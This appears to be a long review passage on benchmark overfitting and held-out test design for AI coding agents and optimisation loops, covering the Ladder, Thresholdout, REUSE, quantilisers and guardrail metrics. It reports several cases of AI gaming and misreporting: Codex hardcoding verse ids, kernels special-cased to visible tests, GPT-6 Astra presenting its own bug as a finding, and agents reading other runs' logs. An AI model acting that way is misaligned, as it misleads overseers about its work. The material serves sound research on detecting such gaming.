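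In a hypothetical example, two models, A and B, attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. Both solve 45 tasks every time and never solve another 40. Each of the other 15 suits one model, which solves it nine times in ten, while the other model solves it one time in ten. If eight of these tasks suit A and seven suit B, A scores 52.9 on average and B scores 52.1. Replacing one task that suits A with one that suits B reverses the scores.

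Running the tasks more often would measure A's lead more precisely, but the choice of tasks would be just as arbitrary. For this comparison, the benchmark is closer to a test with 15 questions than to one with 100. If each of the 15 tasks had been equally likely to suit either model, the gap between A and B would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points across different sets of tasks.

Luu's argument has limits. It depends on someone choosing the replacement tasks with the result in mind, since both models would usually solve or both fail a task picked at random. Replacing one task in a 100-task benchmark can also change the gap between the models by at most 2 points, so a 10-point lead would survive four replacements. Luu doesn't count the tasks in each group, but he points to a second coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, that ranks Opus 4.8 above an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5.

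The quickest way to move up the ranking is to pass more of these same few tasks. If B's developers found a scaffold change that let B pass five of the tasks it usually fails, B would go from slightly behind A to more than 3 points ahead. Whether this made B a better product would depend on the change.

The developers of goose, an open-source coding agent, treat their position on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard as a noisy measure and study the agent's failures, according to *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026). They usually run the benchmark with one of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models instead of the strongest model available, so that enough failures remain to learn from. When goose fails a task that another scaffold completes, it compares the two logs and explains the difference. A person then reads several of these explanations, decides what general lesson they contain, and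 asks goose to make the broader improvement.

This process uncovered two faults. Goose sometimes kept exploring after it had enough information to finish, and ran out of turns. The developers now tell it how many turns it has taken. It also could no longer view image files on disk, because someone had accidentally deleted the tool while improving another feature. The developers restored it. Both fixes should help ordinary users. The team reports that Goose's benchmark score improved, but gives no figures and no results from other tasks.

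They keep a person involved because they expect an agent left alone to write separate instructions for each task. Meta-Harness found its list of available tools without a person choosing what it should learn, so this precaution isn't always necessary. But it is a small burden when the alternative is to use the same 89 tasks for both searching and scoring.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index, which combines many benchmarks.

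*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65% each. The score is the share of an employee's requirements that a model's work meets, on tasks that include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Epoch counts 65% as a failure because a person would still have to find and correct the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

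The gap between benchmark scores and real work has several possible explanations besides developers tuning the leading models to the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare models with earlier models, not with people, so a top score need not mean that the work is good enough to use. An overall index can also hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the two leaders of Epoch's earlier round. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the full index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A workplace that needs more programming than mathematics could prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower total.

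Benchmarks also favour work that a program can grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that require judgement. A model could therefore score well on benchmarks and still be poor at open-ended work, even if nobody trained it for the test.

Model rankings also vary with the kind of "real work" tested. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering. Epoch's result reflects the needs and standards of one organisation.

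Luu found the same kind of mismatch with a benchmark he had just made up, so no company could have tuned for it. Opus was much better than GPT at writing a game-playing program from a single prompt. But that task measured something different from the longer job of building a really strong player. When Luu directed the models through the longer job, GPT did better because Opus kept inventing explanations for its mistakes.

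A sharp drop in scores on new tasks of the same kind, larger for the suspect model than for its rivals, would be better evidence of gaming. So would signs of memorised answers like those OpenAI found. Epoch's comparison changes both the kind of task and the method of grading, so it can't separate gaming from other explanations. It does show that a model can lead an index of benchmarks and still fall short of an employer's standard.

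### Less overfitting than researchers feared

Machine-learning researchers worried about reused tests long before coding agents existed, and two large studies in 2019 were reassuring. One, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, examined a collection of labelled photographs that had been the standard test of image recognition for years. The researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If developers had mainly been fitting the old test, their later gains should have shrunk on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

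The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, covered more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while scores on a hidden part determine the winner. This is close to a keep-if-better loop with a held-out test. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

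Some of the conditions behind these results do not hold for agents. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the sampling error for a model that gets 75% right is about 0.2 points. On an agent benchmark with 89 tasks it is about 4.6 points, so a search can gain far more by luck.

The agent also gets much more feedback than a Kaggle contestant, who learns one number from each submission. A single test in Meta-Harness can produce up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) of logs for the agent to consult. When Lee and colleagues gave the agent only code and scores, the median scaffold reached 34.6% on the classification search set, compared with 50.0% with full access. Logs help an agent diagnose real faults, as they did for goose, but they also reveal much more about the particular tasks than scores alone.

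In recent experiments with scaffolds, some gains carried over to new datasets, related tasks and other models, which would not happen if agents had only memorised the search tasks. But the gains were often smaller there, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 they were small to begin with. These experiments mostly test one tuned scaffold at a time, whereas Recht's team compared many models on old and new tests. A similar study of agents would need to test many models and scaffolds on new tasks written by the original procedure.

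Even then, the models' ranking might be less stable than it was for ImageNet. Most ImageNet classifiers learned from the same photographs, which did not include the test images. The companies behind today's leading models choose their own training data, so exposure to a benchmark's answers can raise one model's score much more than another's.

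## Held-out tests and how they wear out

A test is held out only if its results do not influence which changes the loop keeps. The validation text in Karpathy's loop is therefore not held out. Their influence can also be indirect, as when a person looks at the hidden results and then revises the agent's instructions.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls a held-out set "a promise about unavailable information" and describes accidentally breaking that promise while building a program that recognises songs in concert recordings. The data consisted of pairs of performances. No pair was in both the training and test sets, but a performance could belong to several pairs, so some performances were in both. The fix was to keep all copies of a performance, and sometimes whole shows, on the same side of the split.

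Meiklejohn argues that once a result has shaped a program, the test cases that produced it cannot independently confirm that program or any program derived from it. Deleting the result or asking a different agent to rerun the test does not make the cases independent again. They remain useful for debugging or for testing an unrelated program.

### Hiding cases, hiding scores and disclosing a hidden test

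Hiding the test cases stops an agent from writing code for a particular input, but the loop can still select candidates by their scores on those cases unless the scores are hidden too. Whether to tell the optimiser that hidden cases exist is a separate decision.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop for improving agents that keeps some test cases hidden but records the overall pass rate on them to warn of overfitting. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper presents the similar gains as good evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two extra passes.

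Telling an agent about a hidden test may discourage overfitting. Luu's regex engine did better on unseen benchmarks after he told the agent about such a test, though he had no comparison run. Gallego (2026) found in *Gaming Without an Attacker* that telling the agent which cases are hidden is a mistake. In his experiments, three models wrote graphics-processor kernels for scientific and cryptographic tasks. After each search, he timed the final kernel on a configuration that the loop had never used. Of 53 kernels with a gain on the visible configurations, 16 (30%) failed to carry it over. Two of the 16 were sound, but performance on the hidden configuration was already at the hardware's limits. Most of the others were tuned to the visible settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 made one kernel 8.1 times faster by adding a special path for degree 2, the only degree in the visible tests. At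 degree 3, the kernel ran at 90% of its original speed.

The instructions for three of the tasks accidentally named the hidden configuration. In four runs, the model wrote a special code path for that configuration and passed the hidden test. Gallego then repeated these tasks with and without the leaked name. The four special paths disappeared when the name was removed, and one kernel's speed on the hidden configuration dropped from 2.3 times the original to 0.7 times. The overall share of kernels that passed did not change, so the leak mattered only for some tasks.

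### The Quran-transcript study

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a loop on the same problem with and without a held-out test. The problem was to build a component for an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The component receives an error-prone speech-recognition transcript and must identify the verses and divide the words among them, or report that the recording is not a recitation. The data came from 258 recordings by the app's users, and only four of the recordings were not recitations. The score was the sum of three error rates, for identifying verses, dividing words and rejecting non-recitations, so lower was better. An empty program scored 2.0.

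Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or an hour. In Study 1, the harness scored the programs on recordings the agents could see, and its failure reports included the correct verse numbers.

Codex's average score was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078 (lower is better), so Codex appeared about ten times better. But Codex's three programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hardcoded verse ids, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs detected a particular garbled transcript and returned the matching verse. Two of Codex's programs beat the official answers, which scored 0.008 because the labels of two recordings were inconsistent.

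Both agents had found the same basic method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when Codex was only modestly ahead, and Codex gained most of its lead later. The instructions did not forbid hardcoding.

For Study 2, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes:

- They reserved 107 of the recordings for a hidden test, which they scored themselves after each run.
- They removed the correct answers from the failure reports.
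- They told both agents about the hidden test and warned that memorised answers would not carry over.
- They isolated the runs from one another.

Codex's programs no longer contained any hardcoded verse ids.

| Average score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Study 2, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Study 2, hidden recordings, verses and words only | 0.121 | 0.085 |
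| Study 2, hidden recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex did better on the hidden recitations, contrary to what Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected after Study 1. Its full score was worse because one of its programs accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The hidden set contained only two such recordings, so this one error worsened that run's score by 0.5. Between visible and hidden data, Codex's score worsened by 0.231 and Claude Code's by 0.052. The error explains most of that difference, since without it Codex's figure would be about 0.065.

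Four things changed at once, so the study cannot show which of them ended the memorisation. Removing the answers from the failure reports might have been enough. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge this but still conclude that memorisation vanished with "one paragraph of disclosure". Three runs per agent on one task are also too few to show how either agent behaves in general.

The team isolated the runs because information had leaked between them. One Codex run used a shared version-control database to read the logs from Study 1 and the unfinished program of a Claude Code run. Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory, although no later run picked it up. Nobody had forbidden either action. The team discarded the contaminated runs and repeated them in new copies of the project with no history or hidden data. They could not rule out similar leaks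 in Study 1, whose runs had shared a database.

From these problems they drew five design rules:

1. Score the final program on data that the loop never touches.
2. Keep correct answers out of the feedback.
3. Separate the runs physically instead of relying on instructions.
4. Check the agent's own memory and settings for information from other runs.
5. Report each part of the score separately, and write down predictions before the experiment.

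The program with the best hidden score now runs in the app, with an automatic fallback to the component it replaced. It scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings (lower is better), compared with 0.760 for the old component, which people had improved by hand over several months. On verses and words alone, the improvement is about threefold. The overall ratio is closer to ten because 0.5 of the old component's 0.760 came from wrongly accepting one recording. The old component was also built before this score existed, though its developers had tuned it on about 20 of the same recordings. Choosing the winner by its hidden score made the hidden set part of the selection, so 0.079 is slightly optimistic. The runner-up scored 0.080, so the effect is probably small.

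### How 1,000 random guesses can score 60%

Reusing a hidden test spoils it because every score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no items, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 randomly filled answer sheets and sees only the score for each.

A random sheet has 5,000 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. The average distance from 5,000, in either direction, is 50 × √(2/π), or about 40. The guesser flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so a sheet with 4,960 correct answers then has 5,040. After flipping, the sheets average about 50.4% correct.

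The guesser now combines the sheets by taking the majority answer to each item. Of the 1,000 votes on an item, about 504 are correct on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2 = 15.8. The chance that the majority is right is therefore

Φ(4/15.8) ≈ Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The combined sheet gets about 6,000 items right on this test and would get half right on new ones. Simply submitting the best of the 1,000 random sheets would have given only 51.6%.

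For k sheets and n items, the fake gain is about √(k/n)/π, as long as k is well below n. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses a version of this attack that discards low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them. It shows that rounding the scores gives no protection unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), √(k/n) is the worst-case rate for yes/no tests, and the worst case is milder when each item has many possible answers.

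People can overfit to held-out data without intending to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst looking for useful variables among 10,000 columns of pure noise. The analyst kept variables that appeared to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined the best 500. The model was over 63% accurate on the held-out data but no better than chance on new data. An optimisation loop does something similar when it keeps many small improvements found on one test set.

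Agents that see only scores often overfit much less than in these bad cases, as the Kaggle evidence would suggest. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. The scores the agents saw stayed close to scores on data they had never used. When the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unused data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

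Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect these fake gains. They summarised each method in at most 128 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent, which had to reproduce the method using only the training data. A good method usually fits into a short description, but memorised answers do not. The fresh agent failed to match the visible score at every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

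### The Ladder

The Ladder limits how much a leaderboard reveals. It measures error, so lower is better, and has one setting, the step size η:

1. Start with a best score R of infinity.
2. Measure the new submission's error on the hidden cases.
3. If the error is below R − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and store it as the new R.
4. Report R, whether or not it has changed.

A submission that is worse than the best, or only slightly better, therefore gets the same reply. If errors lie between 0 and 1, R can improve only about 1/η times. Everything the submitter has learned after k submissions amounts to when those improvements happened and how large they were, which takes roughly (1/η) log(k/η) bits to record. This limits the number of different programs that the feedback could have led to. For any single program chosen in advance, a large gap between its error on n random cases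 and its true error is very unlikely. Adding up this small probability over all the possible programs gives the guarantee. A smaller η makes the reported score more precise but reveals more, and the best compromise gives a maximum error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With 10,000 items, going from 1,000 to a million submissions increases this bound by about 13%. The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard is of order √(k/n), which grows about 32-fold over the same range, although the error itself can't exceed its ceiling. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √((log k)/n).

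The Ladder easily protects against the 1,000 random sheets. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the recommended step for 10,000 items is n^(−1/3), or 4.6 percentage points. The scores of random sheets differ by about half a point, so after the first reply the guesser would almost certainly learn nothing more. But the Ladder would also fail to register a real improvement of 3 points. To avoid this problem, Blum and Hardt offer a version whose step is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best so far. This version comes without a proof, but it withstood their attack in simulations and barely changed the rankings when they replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition.

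The guarantee applies when the hidden cases are independent random draws from the population of interest and one submitter receives all the replies. It weakens if people can open several accounts, each with its own Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within ε with M accounts takes on the order of M/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same would apply to parallel agents that share notes but have separate leaderboards.

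A loop can reveal even less by returning only whether the submission beat the best so far. When Bertran and colleagues did this, their agents found models at least as good as those found with full scores, on all eight datasets. On the classification tasks, with at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee each accepted model's accuracy to within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

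### The rising cost of each use

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same idea to the decision about which changes to keep. Their method, called REUSE, returns only that decision and requires stronger evidence the more the loop has used the test. At round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, a comparison may have an error probability of at most

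δ = α · w · v / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

Here α is the acceptable chance of any error in the whole run. The weight w = 1/[t(t + 1)] spreads α over rounds, and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] spreads it over accepted changes. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p earlier rounds produced an accepted change. Multiplied by K^p, it gives the number of histories that could have led to the current candidates. The remaining factor of K covers the candidates in this round.

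Suppose that α is 5%, K is 8, the test has 2,000 pass-or-fail items, and a candidate and the current version get different results on 10% of them. In the first round, δ is 0.0016, and a candidate must be about 2.7 percentage points better for REUSE to detect the improvement reliably. In round 100, after three accepted changes, δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the required improvement rises to about 6 points.

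Sun and colleagues had a small language model tune a program that classifies types of forest cover, in 30 runs of 200 rounds each. A simple loop that always kept the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 did not help on a separate set of 50,000 examples. REUSE accepted about 95 changes, and all of them helped. The final accuracy gains were almost equal, at 7.04 points for the simple loop and 7.02 for REUSE. Bad changes did little lasting damage in this experiment, so the main benefit of REUSE was a more trustworthy record of progress.

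The experiment doesn't show that counting possible histories was necessary. Dividing the 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons also led to no bad changes, even though this simpler rule ignores how earlier decisions shape later candidates. With 2,000 items the rule was too strict and gained only 2.35 points, but with 10,000 items it gained 6.90, close to the 7.19 from REUSE.

### The reusable holdout

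Dwork and colleagues take another approach. Their reusable holdout relies on the difference between visible and hidden results. The main algorithm, Thresholdout, has a threshold T and a budget B, and answers each query as follows:

1. Calculate the score on the visible cases and on the hidden ones.
2. If they differ by less than T, with a little random noise added, return the visible score.
3. Otherwise return the hidden score plus random noise, and reduce B by one.
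4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

An agent whose program does equally well on the training and held-out sets is told only that the scores roughly agree. It receives a held-out score only when the program has overfitted, and added noise hides the effect of any single case. The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data.

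Suppose the agent makes m queries and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β. The proof requires a number of hidden cases of order

(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The required size of the held-out set depends on the number of queries only through logarithms, so a moderately larger set can support far more queries. The set wears out mainly through queries that reveal overfitting. The proof assumes that the hidden cases are independent random draws, that each query averages a quantity between 0 and 1, and that the agent never sees the cases.

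In the experiment with columns of noise, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data and gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy. Dwork and colleagues had Thresholdout add less noise than their proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 1,000 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, requires about 17 million held-out cases. They say these theoretical settings are not meant for direct use.

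Neither guarantee is much use for a typical coding benchmark. With 89 tasks, even the simplified Ladder step of n^(−1/3) is 22 percentage points. The tasks are also usually hand-picked, so they are not a random sample. Both methods are better suited to a company with millions of recorded requests.

### Blind spots shared by hidden and visible cases

Hidden test cases that come from the same source as the visible ones can miss the same faults, even if they stay secret. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returned its input unchanged. The visible tests used only numbers between 0 and 1, and the kernel would have passed any number of hidden tests that did the same. The Ladder and the reusable holdout would have correctly reported a high score, because the kernel did work on such inputs.

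The measurement itself can also be wrong. Meiklejohn's project used a ninety-second rule to detect improvised passages, and the rule labelled several minutes of composed music as a jam. A clean hidden set would have given a more reliable estimate of how often songs met the rule, but the rule would still have mistaken composed music for improvisation.

Gallego recommends that hidden tests vary a property whose possible values an agent cannot list in advance. A cryptographic standard may allow only two or three settings, and an agent can write special code for each. A change in the distribution of the data is harder to anticipate. In one task, the visible data spread the work evenly over many memory locations, while the hidden data concentrated it on a few. Two models' kernels were 8.4 and 6.9 times faster on the visible data but only 1.18 and 1.02 times faster on the hidden data. These tests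 still cover only the properties that someone thinks to vary, and a product may depend on many others.

### Fresh cases, rotating sets and metamorphic checks

Fresh cases make a test fully independent again, provided that nobody uses the results to revise the program being tested. Meiklejohn plans to use each future concert first for testing one frozen version of the recogniser and then for debugging. New cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the original program should run on them too, as in Hu and Tang's check.

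Rotating sets are cheaper but give weaker protection. Suppose the owner of the 10,000-item test divides it into ten sets of 1,000 and changes the set after every 100 submissions. The ratio k/n is the same as before, so the random guesser can still reach about 60% on each set. But its score falls back to 50% on the next set, which shows that the gain was fake. Smaller sets also make scores less precise, since the sampling error is about 1.6 points on 1,000 items and only 0.5 on 10,000. Reusing an old set would restore the fake gain if the program still contained what it had learned from that set.

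Metamorphic testing makes new test cases from old ones and checks that their results are related in a known way. This is useful when nobody knows the right result for either case. It can be applied to run time, which usually has no correct value to compare with. For a regex engine, a tester could replace every letter with the next one in the alphabet, in both the pattern and the text. The matches would stay in the same places, and the search should take about as long as before. An engine that had stored answers for the original text would become much slower.

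Abbasi and Darulova (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, used this method to look for performance bugs in SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They simplified each problem without changing its meaning, using up to two of 51 rules. They then ran each solver five times on both versions and recorded statistically significant differences in running time. A simpler problem should not take longer to solve, but every solver was slower on some of the simplified problems. The largest slowdowns were 33.4-fold for Z3, 5.6-fold for MathSAT, 4.5-fold for cvc5 and 1.8-fold for Bitwuzla. Problems from real programs, and variations on them, exposed far more slowdowns than randomly generated ones. The cvc5 developers confirmed the case reported to them.

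These solvers are established tools, and the study did not suggest that anyone had tuned them to a benchmark, so a large slowdown on a transformed case is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. Some slowdowns have legitimate causes. For example, a regex engine may search first for the letter it expects to be rarest, and changing the letters can make that guess wrong. A loop can allow for this by also timing the original program on the transformed cases. If a patch is three times faster than the original on the benchmark but only 1.1 times faster on the transformed version, most of the gain depends on details that should not matter.

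An agent that knows the transformation can write code for it, so the harness should choose it at random or keep it secret. Transformed cases also have many of the same gaps as the originals, since changing the letters in a short text doesn't make it longer. Changing letters would not have exposed FRE's shortcut for the pattern that matches a whole text, because that pattern has no ordinary letters to change.

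## Guardrail metrics, weaker optimisation and human review

A held-out test can show that a program is faster on new cases, but not whether the extra speed is worth a rise in errors or cost. When no benchmark captures everything people want, a team can limit how much a change may worsen other measures, optimise the score less aggressively, or have people check the results.

### Three ways to handle several measures

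Suppose a shopping website's search takes 400 milliseconds, fails on 0.50% of requests and costs $1.00 per thousand requests. An optimisation loop produces four alternatives.

| Version | Time | Error rate | Cost per thousand requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 400 ms | 0.50% | $1.00 |
| A | 200 ms | 1.50% | $1.00 |
| B | 300 ms | 0.55% | $1.20 |
| C | 340 ms | 0.45% | $1.05 |
| D | 350 ms | 0.50% | $1.10 |

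With a weighted sum, a version might gain a point for every 10 milliseconds saved, lose a point for every 0.1 percentage points of extra errors, and lose another for every extra 10 cents. A then scores 10 points, B 7.5, C 6 and D 4, so the loop picks A, which triples the error rate. The loop would pick B if the error penalty were 1.3 times as large, and C if it were three times as large.

With guardrails, the loop picks the fastest version that stays within set limits, such as an error rate of 0.60% and a cost of $1.25. These limits rule out A, however fast it is, so the loop picks B. Limits are often easier to choose than weights because they can come from a contract or a budget. But a small change in a limit can change the result. If the cost limit were $1.15, the loop would pick C. The loop also gets no credit for staying well inside a limit, so a long search may push the error rate and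 cost up to their limits.

The team can also leave the choice to a person. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. C dominates D, so the loop drops D and presents the other three alongside the current version. The person needs no fixed weights and can consider qualities that nobody measured. However, the list gets longer as the number of measures grows. If 100 versions vary independently on each measure, on average about 14 are undominated with three measures and about 59 with six.

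A team using guardrails should compare each candidate with the original version as well as with the last one accepted. If every change may add 0.1 percentage points to the error rate of the version before it, ten changes can raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. The test also has to be large enough to catch versions that exceed the limit. With 10,000 requests, a version whose true error rate is 0.70% would pass a limit of 0.60% about one time in eight. With 100,000 requests, it would almost never pass. Limits can also conflict, as Amazon's team found when no version of its book codes met all three criteria.

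*Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent* reports a 2026 test of three optimisation loops meant to raise the precision of a company's AI agent while keeping its recall above a floor. Without this guardrail, a loop could raise precision by making the agent report only the easiest cases. For example, an agent that finds 80 of 100 real cases and raises 30 false alarms has a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.80. If it reported only its ten surest cases and got them all right, its precision would rise to 1.0, but its recall would fall to 0.10.

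The agent's precision started at 0.734. A plain loop with Claude Code raised it to 0.818, Karpathy's *autoresearch* to 0.843, and the open-source tool AutoAgent to 0.877. All three found their best version very early, although the whole experiment cost about $67,000. The post concludes that a bigger budget can't replace a better search strategy. Its authors have a commercial interest in that conclusion, because they optimise agents and later worked on this one. They dismiss a fourth method as "very overfit" but give no results on unseen data for the other three. They also omit the recall floor and the recall each loop reached, so the figures don't show what the guardrail prevented.

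### Optimising less hard

If a score has flaws nobody has identified, a team can reduce the damage by not maximising it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented her method for this, called a quantiliser, at a workshop in 2016. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

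A quantiliser starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it chooses from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary behaviour. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative, it follows that

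E[c under the quantiliser] ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = E[c under γ] / q

The bound applies to every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure.

In the earlier toy example, one patch in 1,000 triggers a timer fault, so the top-scoring patch of 10,000 has no true gain on average. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 100 gets a faulty patch about 10% of the time, and its average true gain is 1.1%. If no patches were faulty, the quantiliser would gain 1.2%, less than the 1.7% from picking the top-scoring patch.

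Trying only 100 patches and keeping the best gives a loop almost the same protection as a quantiliser, because best-of-n never makes an outcome more than n times as likely as a single random draw would. In this example the average true gain is 1.0%, with a hundredth of the testing.

Both methods rely on the base distribution being fairly safe. If 10% of an agent's proposals exploit the harness, the bound for q = 1% does not rule out an exploit every time. The bound also covers only one decision. A quantiliser with a 1% chance of accepting a faulty patch in each round has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one over 50 rounds.

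Another approach is to stop the search early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for when to stop. They describe a strategy by a list, η, of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The strategy's expected reward is η · R, the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action.

The possible strategies form a region with flat walls. Optimisation starts inside the region and moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises as well. When the search hits a wall, it has to move along the wall, where the proxy keeps rising more slowly but the true reward may start to fall.

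The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward. The search should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < ‖R₁‖ sin θ

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy vector. (Lengths and angles leave out any part of the rewards that no strategy can affect.) To see why the rule works, let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy. The proxy then rises by ‖R₁‖ cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward points a further θ away from the step, so it falls if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. If θ is 30°, the search stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest possible rate.

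Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In most experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If a team sets θ too low, the search may stop too late, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

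A coding loop has no obvious equivalent of these distances and angles. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. A team could do this for known flaws in its score, but not for a quality that neither the score nor the experts considered. None of the agent loops described so far uses a quantiliser or this stopping rule, so it is unknown how well either would work there. A cruder rule is to stop when the score levels off. In the enterprise-agent test, this would have saved much of the money and lost little or no precision.

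### Reading changes and releasing them gradually

Human reviewers can notice harm that nobody defined in advance, as engineers at Langfuse and Listen Labs did when they read their agents' changes. They can also get a stalled loop working again. Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that his loops tend to become less productive over time. After a few days or a week unattended, a loop usually still does some useful work, but far less than if he had checked it daily. Having agents criticise the work from different points of view helped, but didn't replace him. Luu is describing his own experience and gives no measurements.

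While building a program to play the board game Azul, Luu found it easy to make a series of changes that let the program beat all its earlier versions, an apparent gain of 1,000 or 2,000 rating points. Yet it played no better against people or against programs with a different style. Agents working alone failed at the task. But Luu, who knew nothing about such programs at the start, spent about 20 hours directing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the resulting program seemed stronger than the Azul world champion, according to the champion.

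Luu attributes this partly to looking for the causes of faults instead of removing the symptoms. At one point the program almost always opened in the same column of the board. He swapped columns in some of the training games instead of penalising that column directly, and this made the program play better in general.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured the value of human direction. They had an agent build a benchmark of ten tasks for other research agents and revise it over ten rounds. The tasks had to be hard but fair, so a lower score for the models attempting them was better. The two runs with human direction produced a benchmark on judging replies to peer reviewers, while in the run without it the agent chose its own subject.

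| Human direction | Score of a model used in the loop | Score of a held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 |

This comparison is inexact because the unaided agent had a different subject and the detailed instructions came with better source material. In a cleaner second experiment, Li and colleagues split a stalled loop on another benchmark in two. The half that continued alone scored 88.1, compared with 64.2 for the half that received three specific instructions. On the held-out model, the scores were 83.8 and 48.8.

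A low score could also mean that the tasks were broken or impossible, so AI judges checked every version for faults. In one run, the version with the lowest score so far, 47.4, failed the feasibility check. The loop would have built on that version if it had used only scores, but it went back to an earlier one and later reached 43.5 with tasks that passed every check.

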